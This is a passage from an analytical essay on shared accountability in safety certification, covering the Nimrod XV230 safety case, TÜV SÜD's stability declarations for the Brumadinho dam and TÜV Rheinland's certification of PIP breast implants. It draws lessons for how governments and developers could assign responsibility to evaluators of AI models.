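Open entries are acceptable in themselves if they are listed honestly, because the customer can then see what work remains. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it had left unfinished.

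BAE's customer could still have found this out from BAE's reports, but the project team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and its people asked no intelligent questions at the handover. QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The project team then graded the outstanding risks itself and judged H73 "Tolerable". Safety engineers usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so even a catastrophe can count as tolerable if they think it improbable enough. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. His evidence suggests that the decision was shared, but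 Haddon-Cave attributed the grading to the project team alone, after BAE had handed over its work. Army Technology reported that Baber conceded mistakes in the hazard assessment and called the position of the fuel couplings a "fundamental design flaw".

The signatories had one more chance in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, before the team had finished the safety case. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

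### An adviser who signs without reading

Each organisation had a reason to think that another would catch what it missed. BAE passed the hazards it had not finished assessing to a customer that could commission more work. The project team had a document written by the company that knew the aircraft best and approved by an independent adviser. QinetiQ was commenting on two other organisations' work. Haddon-Cave accused the project team of having "outsourced its thinking" and described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

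The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. People could therefore believe there was an independent audit when no one had clearly agreed to carry one out. QinetiQ's independence was also questionable, since the ministry had created the company from its own research agency in 2001 and still owned a large stake in it.

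An adviser like this can be worse than none. Suppose a project team catches 60% of serious errors when working alone, but only 30% when it believes an expert has already checked, and that a diligent adviser catches half of these errors whether or not the team does. Together they miss 35% of the errors (0.7 × 0.5) and catch 65%. If the adviser signs without reading, the team catches only 30%, half as many as it would catch with no adviser.

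These percentages are invented, but they show why a government or developer that adds an evaluator should find out what the evaluator has read. A French joint auditor must record what it looked at in its partner's files before it signs. Under a similar rule, QinetiQ would have had nothing to record about BAE's reports, and the project team could have noticed this before accepting the safety case.

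Stating what a signature means would also help. A signatory may be agreeing that a report fairly represents the situation as far as they know, endorsing it as meeting policy and good practice, or authorising its release. The Ministry of Defence lists review, approval and endorsement separately in its online safety procedures. Somebody who has not read a report cannot honestly agree to it or endorse it. If a signature comes with no explanation, a court would have to decide which of these meanings a reader could reasonably take from it, and readers will usually assume more than the signatory intended.

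### Who took the blame

Haddon-Cave criticised organisations and individuals separately. He singled out ten people, eight for their part in the safety case and two for how they had run the ministry's logistics organisation.

| Organisation | Responsibility | Main failings | People criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Substantial | Left the analysis unfinished and misled its customer about it | Chief airworthiness engineer, task leader, flight systems and avionics manager |
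| Ministry project team | Substantial | Did not supervise or check the work, and misjudged the fire risk | Team leader, head of air vehicle, safety manager |
| QinetiQ | A share | Signed off reports it had not read | Task manager, technical assurance manager |
| Ministry logistics organisation | Two successive chiefs bore "particular responsibility" | Put savings and reorganisation ahead of airworthiness | General Sir Sam Cowan, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger |

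Cowan and Pledger had not written or approved the safety case, but they ran the organisation the project team worked in. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while Britain fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. A team reviewing the Nimrod fleet had warned in 1998 about shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as emotive "crew-room level" comment.

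Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior officers responsible for airworthiness above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but he did not think the pressures excused those failures. Dennis Thompson's approach to the problem of many hands would give a similar result. Lack of time helps explain why a manager checked a report badly, but he could still have refused to sign it or said openly that he had not checked it.

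A website critical of the review, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the ministry's failures began before 1998 and that Baber had done more than his predecessors. If that is right, Haddon-Cave put too much of the blame on the people who happened to be in charge when the safety case was due. It would not reduce QinetiQ's responsibility, because the company could have read the reports regardless of what had happened before 1998.

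The coroner was in one respect harsher about the ministry than Haddon-Cave, saying it had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave considered this unjustified because he saw problems of structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. They also disagreed about where the fuel had probably come from. BAE used the remaining uncertainty in its first response, saying the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But doubts about the source do little to defend the safety case, which should have dealt with the hot pipe wherever the fuel came from.

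BAE Systems (2009) said it deeply regretted the deaths, had learned from mistakes in its safety review and had already made improvements. QinetiQ said it needed time to study the report and would try to learn from it. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised in a Ministry of Defence statement and acknowledged "key areas where we have failed in our duty".

### When a ministry is one of the signatories

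Haddon-Cave could assign blame, but he could not award damages or dismiss or convict anyone. Those decisions belonged to courts, employers and prosecutors, who apply different tests.

The crew's families were in a much better position to sue than investors who have relied on an audit. Since 1987, members of the British armed forces and their families have been able to sue the government for negligence. The deaths were physical harm, so it would not have mattered that the crew had never read the safety case. In *Perrett v. Collins*, the English Court of Appeal had already held that an inspector who certified an aircraft owed a duty to a passenger. BAE and QinetiQ could have argued that the ministry made the final decision to fly, but an inspector's customer also makes that decision. English law generally makes each party liable in full for harm they have jointly caused, and all three organisations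 could afford to pay. A family could therefore have sued whichever was easiest to prove careless and left it to seek contribution from the others.

A family would also have had to prove that a better safety case would have saved the crew. Haddon-Cave concluded that it would have, because the people preparing it would have found the fire risks and dealt with them. The ministry stopped refuelling the Nimrod MR2 in the air after the accident, which supports his conclusion. But a ministry short of money and fighting two wars might have accepted the risk even if somebody had described it correctly, though the people accepting it would then have understood it.

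Criminal responsibility was much harder to establish. British safety inspectors can prosecute a company but can only formally censure a ministry. The Corporate Manslaughter Act covers government departments, but it took effect in April 2008, too late to apply to this accident, and exempts most combat operations. To convict an individual of manslaughter, a prosecutor must prove that the person's own negligence was gross and caused the deaths, which is difficult when eight people in three organisations contributed to one document.

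A public body is therefore an unusual co-signatory. It can have a stake in the outcome, even though its name reassures readers because it has no shareholders and owes its duty to the public. The ministry wanted the Nimrods to keep flying, partly because their replacements were years late. Haddon-Cave thought that, without those delays, XV230 would probably have been out of service by the time of the accident. The ministry also employed the crew and set the airworthiness rules for its own aircraft. A fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another.

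A government would have a similar conflict of interest if it signed a safety case for an AI model that its own departments wanted to use. It could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a body that neither buys the model nor answers to the department that does.

### One person who answers for the risk

In December 2009 Ainsworth told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority, change how it managed airworthiness and revise its relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying and checks that the armed forces follow them, so the people who must meet budgets and keep aircraft flying no longer regulate themselves.

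The armed forces also introduced duty holders, named commanders who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Duty holders must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and stop the flying if it is not. There are duty holders at several levels, so a commander who cannot make a risk acceptable can refer it to a more senior one. The project team still supplies the engineering evidence, but the duty holder decides whether to fly.

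Haddon-Cave also recommended that the ministry write its safety cases in-house and call them "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that an aircraft was safe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, under which a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Eight years later, he explained his ideas to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

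The new name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for the armed forces, still refers to "Air System Safety Cases". But the manual uses the Nimrod as an example of what to avoid, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the same mistakes. Writing a safety case in-house ensures that the people who fly the aircraft understand the argument. It also loses some of the detachment an outside author can bring, so an independent reviewer becomes more important.

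The argument for a single duty holder is that the signatories can no longer each assume that somebody else understands the whole safety case. A commander who would have to explain a crew's deaths has a strong reason to ask why 40% of the hazards are still open. Victims and Parliament also know whom to question. None of the three Nimrod organisations could easily have given a complete answer, because BAE did not decide whether to fly, the project team had not done the analysis, and QinetiQ had not read it.

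But one named person, Baber, was already formally responsible for the Nimrod's airworthiness, under authority delegated through the chain of command. This did not prevent the accident, partly because he also had to deliver savings and reorganise his team, and partly because the team had delegated the safety case to a relatively junior person without proper supervision. The reform gave the responsibility to a commander who could ground the aircraft, and added an outside regulator to check how the commander used that power. Those changes probably matter more than having a name on the document.

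The harder objection is that a duty holder knows only what other people disclose. A named commander who insisted on reading BAE's reports, or on having a competent person read them, would have discovered the open hazards whatever BAE said at the meetings. But if BAE had left H73 out of its reports, the commander could have done little. Making one person accountable encourages that person to ask questions without giving anyone else a reason to answer truthfully. It may even give a supplier a reason not to, if the supplier expects the duty holder to take the blame.

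Suppliers and advisers must therefore remain responsible for their own statements. BAE could have signed a list of every hazard it had not finished assessing and confirmed that the list was complete. If the list was false, BAE would have been responsible, and the commander could have shown that he had asked the right question. The commander would also have needed the right to speak to the engineers who had done the work, because managers may leave the engineers' doubts out of their summaries.

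Short tenures are another weakness. Cowan ran the logistics organisation for less than three and a half years and Pledger for just over two, so neither was there for the whole of the safety case, and both had left before XV230 caught fire. A duty holder who takes over an aircraft also takes on judgements made by people who have moved on. It would be unfair to hold a new commander responsible for every old mistake, but it would be reasonable to give them a fixed period to review the safety case and hold them responsible for it after that.

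An AI developer that named one executive as its duty holder would have the same difficulties. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the first alert in June 2026 and advised against stopping the hacking evaluation. An executive responsible for that evaluation could have overruled them only if somebody had passed the alert on. Naming the executive would have settled who had to explain the decision afterwards, but OpenAI would also have needed a rule about which alerts its staff had to report and to whom.

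## The stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam

QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. Brazilian prosecutors make a graver accusation against the engineers who certified a mining dam at Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais. They say the engineers knew the dam was unsafe and declared it stable anyway. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. It collapsed on January 25, 2019, and the mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, an inspection company based in Munich, had certified it. (TÜV Rheinland is a separate company.)

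The dam was 86 metres high and held back tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. Vale had acquired it in 2001 and described it as inactive and on its way to being dismantled, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). But the mine's offices and canteen still stood below it, and most of the dead worked for Vale or its contractors.

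### Two signatures on one declaration

Brazil's 2010 dam safety law makes the owner responsible for keeping a dam safe. Twice a year, the owner must also send the mining regulator a stability declaration from a specialist auditor, and must stop operations if it cannot, as Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary issued declarations for the Brumadinho dam on June 13 and September 26, 2018.

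The regulator's standard form contained a short statement that the signer had inspected the dam and attested that it was stable. An engineer signed for TÜV SÜD's subsidiary as the person technically responsible, and a Vale geologist signed for the owner. The engineer was giving a professional judgement, but the form left unclear whether the owner's signature meant that Vale had checked the calculations or was only passing them on. Vale could hardly claim to know less than its certifier, since it had years of measurements from the dam and earlier assessors' results.

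### A margin of nine percent

A slope's factor of safety is the strength available to hold it in place divided by the strength needed. At 1.0 the slope is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the Brumadinho dam, or 9% more strength than it needed. The calculation assumed that water could not drain out of the tailings during a failure. This matters because waterlogged tailings can suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid (liquefaction).

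The margin has to cover mistakes in the estimate, because nobody can measure the strength of every part of a dam. With a factor of 1.09, the dam fails if its real strength is about 8% lower than the engineers believed, compared with 23% for a factor of 1.3. A panel of experts that Vale convened in 2017 recommended a factor of at least 1.3.

TÜV SÜD's engineers accepted a lower minimum of 1.05, which the dam met. Brazil's technical standard left the minimum for this kind of calculation to the engineers' judgement, and the regulator imposed 1.3 only after the collapse. TÜV SÜD therefore maintains that the declarations complied with the law and the technical standards of the time. The victims' lawyers say the company used weaker standards than Brazilian law and international norms required, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026).

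A Munich court hearing the victims' claims has asked a professor of geotechnics to advise whether 1.09 was enough, Folhapress reported in *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). Complying with the standard does not settle that question, because when a standard leaves a number to an engineer's judgement, that judgement still has to be sound. The engineers knew how uncertain their estimates were, and they were certifying a dam with hundreds of people working below it. It is hard to see why a smaller margin than the owner's own experts had advised would have been enough.

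The declaration also hid the dispute, because it recorded that the dam was stable but not that it had scored 1.09 against a recommended 1.3. An official who read only the declaration could not have known how close the decision had been. An AI evaluator that reports only that a model is "below the danger threshold" leaves out the same information. It should publish the score, the threshold and who chose the threshold.

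### Replacing an assessor that refuses to sign

According to prosecutors in Minas Gerais, an engineering firm called Potamos calculated a safety factor of 1.06 for the dam in late 2017 and would not accept it as adequate. Vale then gave the work to TÜV SÜD. The prosecutors say that another firm, Tractebel, declined to sign the declaration due in September 2018, and that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD again.

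According to the victims' lawsuit, TÜV SÜD's staff worried in internal messages from May 2018 that the company would lose contracts with the mining company Vale if it declined to certify some of Vale's structures. One engineer predicted that Vale would pressure them to say whether they would sign even if the dam did not pass. Último Segundo reported that prosecutors believe the messages show that TÜV SÜD's staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to Vale.

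The messages are strong evidence that the engineers felt pressure, but they don't prove that pressure changed the result. An engineer can doubt a structure in May and honestly change their mind by June after more work. The judges will have to decide whether TÜV SÜD's engineers had learned anything new about the dam in those weeks or had only found a lower standard that it could meet.

An owner that can replace its assessor is more likely to get an unsafe dam approved, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe dam by mistake. An owner that must accept the first firm's answer gets approval 20% of the time, while one that can try three firms gets it 49% of the time, if the firms make their judgements independently. The regulator sees the approval but not the refusals, so it can't tell that the signature is weaker evidence of safety than usual.

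Rules on who pays an assessor can reduce commercial pressure, but they would not reveal an earlier refusal. Financial auditing partly solves this problem. An American listed company that changes its auditor must disclose recent disagreements with the old one, and the old auditor states in a filed letter whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for dams would have required Vale to tell the regulator that another firm had declined to sign, and why. It would also have required TÜV SÜD to explain why it disagreed with that firm.

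AI developers can replace evaluators just as easily, and nothing obliges them to disclose it. An evaluator could protect itself and its successors by insisting on a contract that lets it announce that it began an assessment and did not sign. A developer would have reason to object, because readers would suspect a safety problem even if the evaluator had withdrawn over fees or staffing. The evaluator could address this by including a sentence on why it did not sign.

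### How the signatories explain themselves

On the day of the collapse, Vale said that the dam had declarations of stability from TÜV SÜD, an international company specialising in this kind of engineering, and that its factor of safety was above the Brazilian reference value. The Brazilian standard set a value for calculations that assume water can drain freely, and the dam did much better on those. But when a dam passes one calculation comfortably and another by a few percent, its safety depends on the worse result. *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD* (2026) reports that Vale declined to comment when TNOnline asked about the German case in May 2026.

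TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. In a statement printed in Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the company said the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. It added that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations without the German parent company's involvement.

The regulator required a new stability declaration every six months, so a reader could reasonably take each one to mean that the dam would hold until the next. The claim that the dam was stable at the time is true only in the narrow sense that it was still standing. The November inspection is weak evidence of stability, because inspectors walking over a dam can see cracks and leaks but not how strong the tailings inside are.

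TÜV SÜD has a better argument about what triggered the collapse. A 2021 report by Brazil's Federal Police identified drilling that injected water into the dam as the decisive cause, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. If Vale, the dam's owner, ordered that work after September 2018, TÜV SÜD can argue that Vale changed the conditions the declaration had assumed. The victims can reply that a dam needs a large enough safety margin to withstand ordinary work on it.

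### Who has paid so far

Victims, prosecutors and regulators have pursued the two companies in several places, with very different results.

| Forum | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors, 2021 | Vale | R$37.7 billion (about $7 billion at the time), of which Vale says it has carried out 81% |
| Brazil's federal comptroller | Vale | R$86 million fine, which a higher court has upheld |
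| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Vale | $55.9 million settlement in 2023 |
| Federal criminal court in Minas Gerais | 16 people, Vale and TÜV SÜD | Hearings continue until May 2027, with no convictions |
| Civil court in Munich | TÜV SÜD | Claims of more than €600 million, with a ruling expected in 2027 |
| Public prosecutors in Munich | A German TÜV SÜD manager | An investigation since 2019, but no charge |

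Vale said in a statement to Portal do Holanda for *Após 7 anos, Justiça inicia audiências sobre a tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026) that it had paid 81% of the settlement, which would amount to roughly R$30 billion of the original total. Much of the settlement pays for public works and environmental repairs rather than compensation for individuals. In 2019, Vale separately agreed with labour prosecutors to pay R$700,000 to each parent, child and spouse of a worker who had died.

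People who lost land, health or income have fared worse. *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that, according to groups representing them, the state and Vale negotiated the 2021 settlement without them. The groups also say that most have received no individual compensation because Vale keeps appealing rulings in their favour. In October 2026 a judge suspended the monthly aid of R$803 per family that Vale had been paying to families along the polluted river, according to *Atingidos por rompimento de barragem da Vale exigem retomada do auxílio emergencial* (Folha Popular). Prosecutors objected that the settlement had never covered continuing damage. *Ibram pede ao STF que tire o MPMG da ação sobre auxílio* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November a Supreme Court judge had released the payments, worth R$133 million a month, and a mining industry association was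 asking the court to block them again.

The comptroller fined Vale for withholding information about the dam's stability, not for the deaths, and the judges who upheld the fine agreed that withholding it was an offence against the public administration under Brazil's anti-corruption law, Brasil de Fato reported. The American regulator had accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Neither agency had to prove that a better declaration would have saved anyone, which helps explain why they finished before the criminal courts.

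TÜV SÜD has paid the Munich claimants nothing so far, because it denies liability and the court has not ruled. Its main penalty has been a Brazilian court order that bans it from issuing new reports of this kind in the country.

### Criminal charges against people who signed

Prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with 270 counts of aggravated homicide. Brazilian law treats a killing as intentional if the accused wanted it, or if they foresaw that someone might die and accepted the risk. Prosecutors do not claim that anyone wanted the dam to fail, so a central question is whether the engineers foresaw possible deaths and accepted that risk when they signed. This kind of intent is harder to prove than carelessness but carries much heavier sentences.

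Three TÜV SÜD engineers are charged over their part in issuing declarations despite signs that the dam was unsafe. A Vale engineer is charged with obtaining improper declarations and failing to take emergency measures, A Gazeta reported. Prosecutors are therefore treating asking for a false declaration as seriously as signing one. This seems right if the person asking knows as much about the danger as the person signing.

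In June 2026 these four defendants asked the Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the federal and state courts, to end the case. They argued that the original charges had described liquefaction without a specific trigger, and that the police report on drilling had therefore changed the accusation against them. The judges unanimously rejected this argument. Sebastião Reis Júnior, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that years of neglect and a final trigger can both contribute to the same collapse.

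The court was more divided about Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time, voting three to two in April to restore charges that a lower court had dismissed in 2024. One judge in the majority cited an allegation that Schvartsman had tried to identify an employee who had anonymously raised concerns about the dams. A dissenting judge replied that Vale had more than 500 dams and that expecting its chief executive to study the raw data for each would require "omniscience", according to Gazeta's *STJ tem maioria para que ex-CEO da Vale volte à condição de*. Schvartsman denies responsibility, and his lawyers say he had been in the job for only 17 months and had ordered extra audits of every dam.

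The dissenting judge has a point about raw data, but an executive can ask whether any assessor has refused to sign without seeing that data. A chief executive who never asks should bear some responsibility for not knowing. Failing to ask may not amount to homicide, however, and a court could reasonably punish it less severely than signing in bad faith.

Nobody has had a full trial yet. The same higher court threw out the first indictment because state prosecutors had filed it in a state court instead of a federal one, according to *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*. Hearings in the federal case began in February 2026, seven years after the collapse. The judge will question the defendants between March and May 2027, Itabira Online reported, and can then decide whether to send them to a jury trial.

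German prosecutors have been even slower. They are investigating a TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide, an offence that does not require proof that he accepted the risk of deaths. The time limit for prosecuting him expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the original complaint. The prosecutors told Folhapress that the case was unusually complex and that they had struggled to obtain and translate Brazilian documents.

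### Suing the certifier's parent company abroad

About 1,500 victims and relatives, along with the towns of Brumadinho and Mário Campos, are suing TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich, where it has its headquarters. A parent company may be able to pay for a disaster when its local subsidiary can't. The claimants can sue the parent in Germany, but European rules require the judges to apply the law of the country where the damage happened. The court therefore needed an expert on Brazilian law, and did not appoint one until 2023.

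The choice of law may help the victims, because Brazilian environmental law can hold both direct and indirect polluters liable without proof of carelessness. If the court decides that a certifier can be an indirect polluter, the claimants will not need to show that the calculation was careless. They will still need to connect the parent company to the certificate, and the certificate to the deaths.

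Evidence about the parent's role began to emerge on December 2, 2026, when the court questioned one of the Brazilian engineers. He said his colleagues had regarded a German engineer as something like a superior, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (2026). But he said he had not discussed technical questions with the German engineer, as Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reported. The witness is a defendant in Brazil, so he has reason to be careful about what he says.

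The claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says that Brazilian staff presented their doubts to the German engineer in May 2018 and that the decision to certify followed immediately. If the engineer approved that decision, the parent company can no longer say that it was not involved. Its defence is much stronger if he only listened to a presentation he could not assess. The court wants to know what data he had and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from it.

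The link between the certificate and the deaths is also disputed. The victims argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the authorities would have restricted the mine, warned people and evacuated those in danger. The law required operations to stop if a dam had no declaration, but this dam was already inactive, so stopping work on it would have saved lives only if somebody had also moved the people below it. Vale might also have found another firm to sign, although it would be strange if TÜV SÜD could escape liability because a competitor might have been equally careless.

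The same issue could arise with AI evaluators that belong to larger groups. Faculty, for example, is part of Accenture. If Faculty's assessment of Anthropic's models proved false, victims would want to know whether Accenture had supervised the work or only let its name be used. A parent company that lets its name reassure readers should say in the assessment whether it accepts responsibility for the result.

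### What the owner and the certifier each bring

Vale could pay tens of billions of reais and stay in business, which a certifier could not. But Vale could not certify its own dam, so it needed an outside firm to sign the stability declaration. TÜV SÜD did so for a fee that was tiny compared with the harm a mistake could cause. This arrangement allowed Vale to carry on and gave TÜV SÜD a reason to keep Vale happy.

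When the dam failed, Vale could cite the certifier's expertise, and TÜV SÜD could cite the owner's control of the site. But an owner that obtains a declaration it knows to be unsound and a certifier that signs it can both be fully to blame. Joint and several liability would prevent this dispute from delaying compensation. It would give TÜV SÜD less reason to be careful, however, if Vale paid the victims and then chose not to seek contribution from TÜV SÜD because the firm might reveal what Vale had known.

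Each company could have taken responsibility for a different part of the declaration. Vale could have certified that it had given TÜV SÜD every earlier calculation and the name of every firm that had declined to sign. TÜV SÜD could have certified that it had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, had accepted a minimum of 1.05 although Vale's experts had recommended 1.3, and could explain why. An engineer might have found TÜV SÜD's statement much harder to sign than one that only called the dam stable.

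## Certified breast implants and European rules for AI

The Brumadinho claimants are still waiting for a German court to decide whether a certifier must compensate people it never dealt with. French courts have already ruled against TÜV Rheinland, a competitor of TÜV SÜD, on a similar question. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer in the south of France, which secretly filled implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that PIP sold almost a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010 and that, by one estimate, there were 400,000 victims.

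French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The gel could inflame tissue, and the implants risked rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. PIP's insurance covered at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The policy also excluded harm outside France, a restriction that the European Union's highest court allowed in 2020, as Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains. Many victims sued the certifier because they needed a defendant that could pay.

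### What a notified body checks

European law requires many products to carry a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, a private company that a national government has authorised to issue such certificates. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

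A German company in the TÜV Rheinland group was PIP's notified body from 1997. It approved the quality system that covered how PIP designed, made and checked its implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design and certified it in March 2004. TÜV did not certify that each implant was safe, but it had to return periodically to see whether PIP was following the approved procedures.

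Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out these visits or took part in them. The two companies made 13 visits between 1997 and January 2010 and reported no breach of the rules. PIP knew when the auditors were coming. Before each visit, it switched production to the approved gel and hid all signs of the unapproved one, according to *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

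The French litigation centred on one clue that PIP left in its computer records. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel but had not invented any purchases of the approved gel. The records therefore correctly showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year that should have contained it. TÜV's auditors visited PIP that November and inspected the purchasing department.

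### The European ruling in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what medical device law required of a notified body, and the Court answered on February 16, 2017.

The court held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who eventually use the devices. The body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but if it had evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate patients. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth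 Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, described this as batting the question back to the national courts.

One difficulty with the ruling is that a certifier must react to warning signs but has no general duty to examine the records where it would find them. Ms Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. A German appeal court had found no breach of duty by TÜV, and the Bundesgerichtshof had to accept that court's findings of fact.

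### Thirteen years of French judgments

The French litigation began earlier and went back and forth for much longer.

| Date | Court | Result for TÜV | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable | Provisional payment of €3,400 to each of 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable | 2013 awards overturned |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in a second case | Provisional payment of €3,000 to each claimant, about 20,000 people |
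| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, the highest civil court | 2015 judgment set aside | Paris appeal court to reconsider |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable | None |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable | 13,456 claimants admitted |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 | Provisional payments of up to €6,000 to many of the women |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liability confirmed | Lyon appeal court to reconsider the dates |
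| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | First final awards | €6,000 to €47,000 to each of 371 women |

The first Toulon judgment held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV had paid victims €5.8 million by the time the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Cour de cassation then found that the Aix judges had failed to ask whether a check of PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to the number of implants it sold, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

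In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the missing purchases in 2004 were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered.

TÜV's lawyers had a serious defence. PIP bought several other gels from the same supplier for different products, so an auditor would have had to separate the orders for one gel, count the implants that needed it and allow for stock left over from earlier years. The lawyers argued that the law required this work only if something had already cast doubt on the gel. They also said that between 2002 and 2007 the rate of reported ruptures had stayed close to the average for other manufacturers, at about 0.04%. But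 TÜV's own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The defence would be stronger if PIP had only bought less of the gel, but it bought none for a year, and it is hard to see how an auditor who was checking supplies could have overlooked that.

TÜV's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained to AFP that the courts were pursuing the company that had validated the procedures even though PIP had committed the fraud. PIP's deception explains why the auditors never saw the industrial gel, but not why they failed to notice the lack of approved gel, since the records of the approved gel were genuine.

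The courts also disagreed about when TÜV should have acted. The Aix judges made it liable for implants sold from April 2001, and the Paris judges only from September 2006. A woman who received her implants in 2005 could succeed in Aix and fail in Paris. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates, because the fraud had not begun by 2001 and the Paris judges had themselves found that the gel purchases were already suspicious before 2006. It sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

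Most women received only advances while doctors assessed their injuries. The first final awards came in January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors' visit. They went to 341 British women, 17 Bulgarian, 12 Irish and one Colombian, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

### The subcontractor that signed the reports

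In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the judges rejected TÜV Rheinland France's argument that it could not be at fault because only the notified body in Germany could decide whether to keep the certificate in force. They noted that the French company's auditors had signed all but one of the final reports, played down the problems they found and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The company had also grown steadily closer to PIP. It managed PIP's dealings with the notified body and set that body's fee.

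The judges held both companies liable *in solidum*, which works much like joint and several liability. The same reasoning could apply to an AI evaluator that runs tests for a lead signatory. If the evaluator knows that the lead signatory will rely on its recommendation, it cannot safely assume that only the party named on the final certificate can be held liable.

TÜV also objected to paying women outside Europe, arguing that the CE mark exists to let products circulate within the European market. The court replied that users elsewhere trust the mark too. Health authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico had acted against the implants after the French warning, which suggested that suspending the certificate earlier would have stopped sales there as well. Developers release AI models in many countries, so an assessor whose findings other countries rely on could face claims worldwide.

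### Why German patients had a harder case

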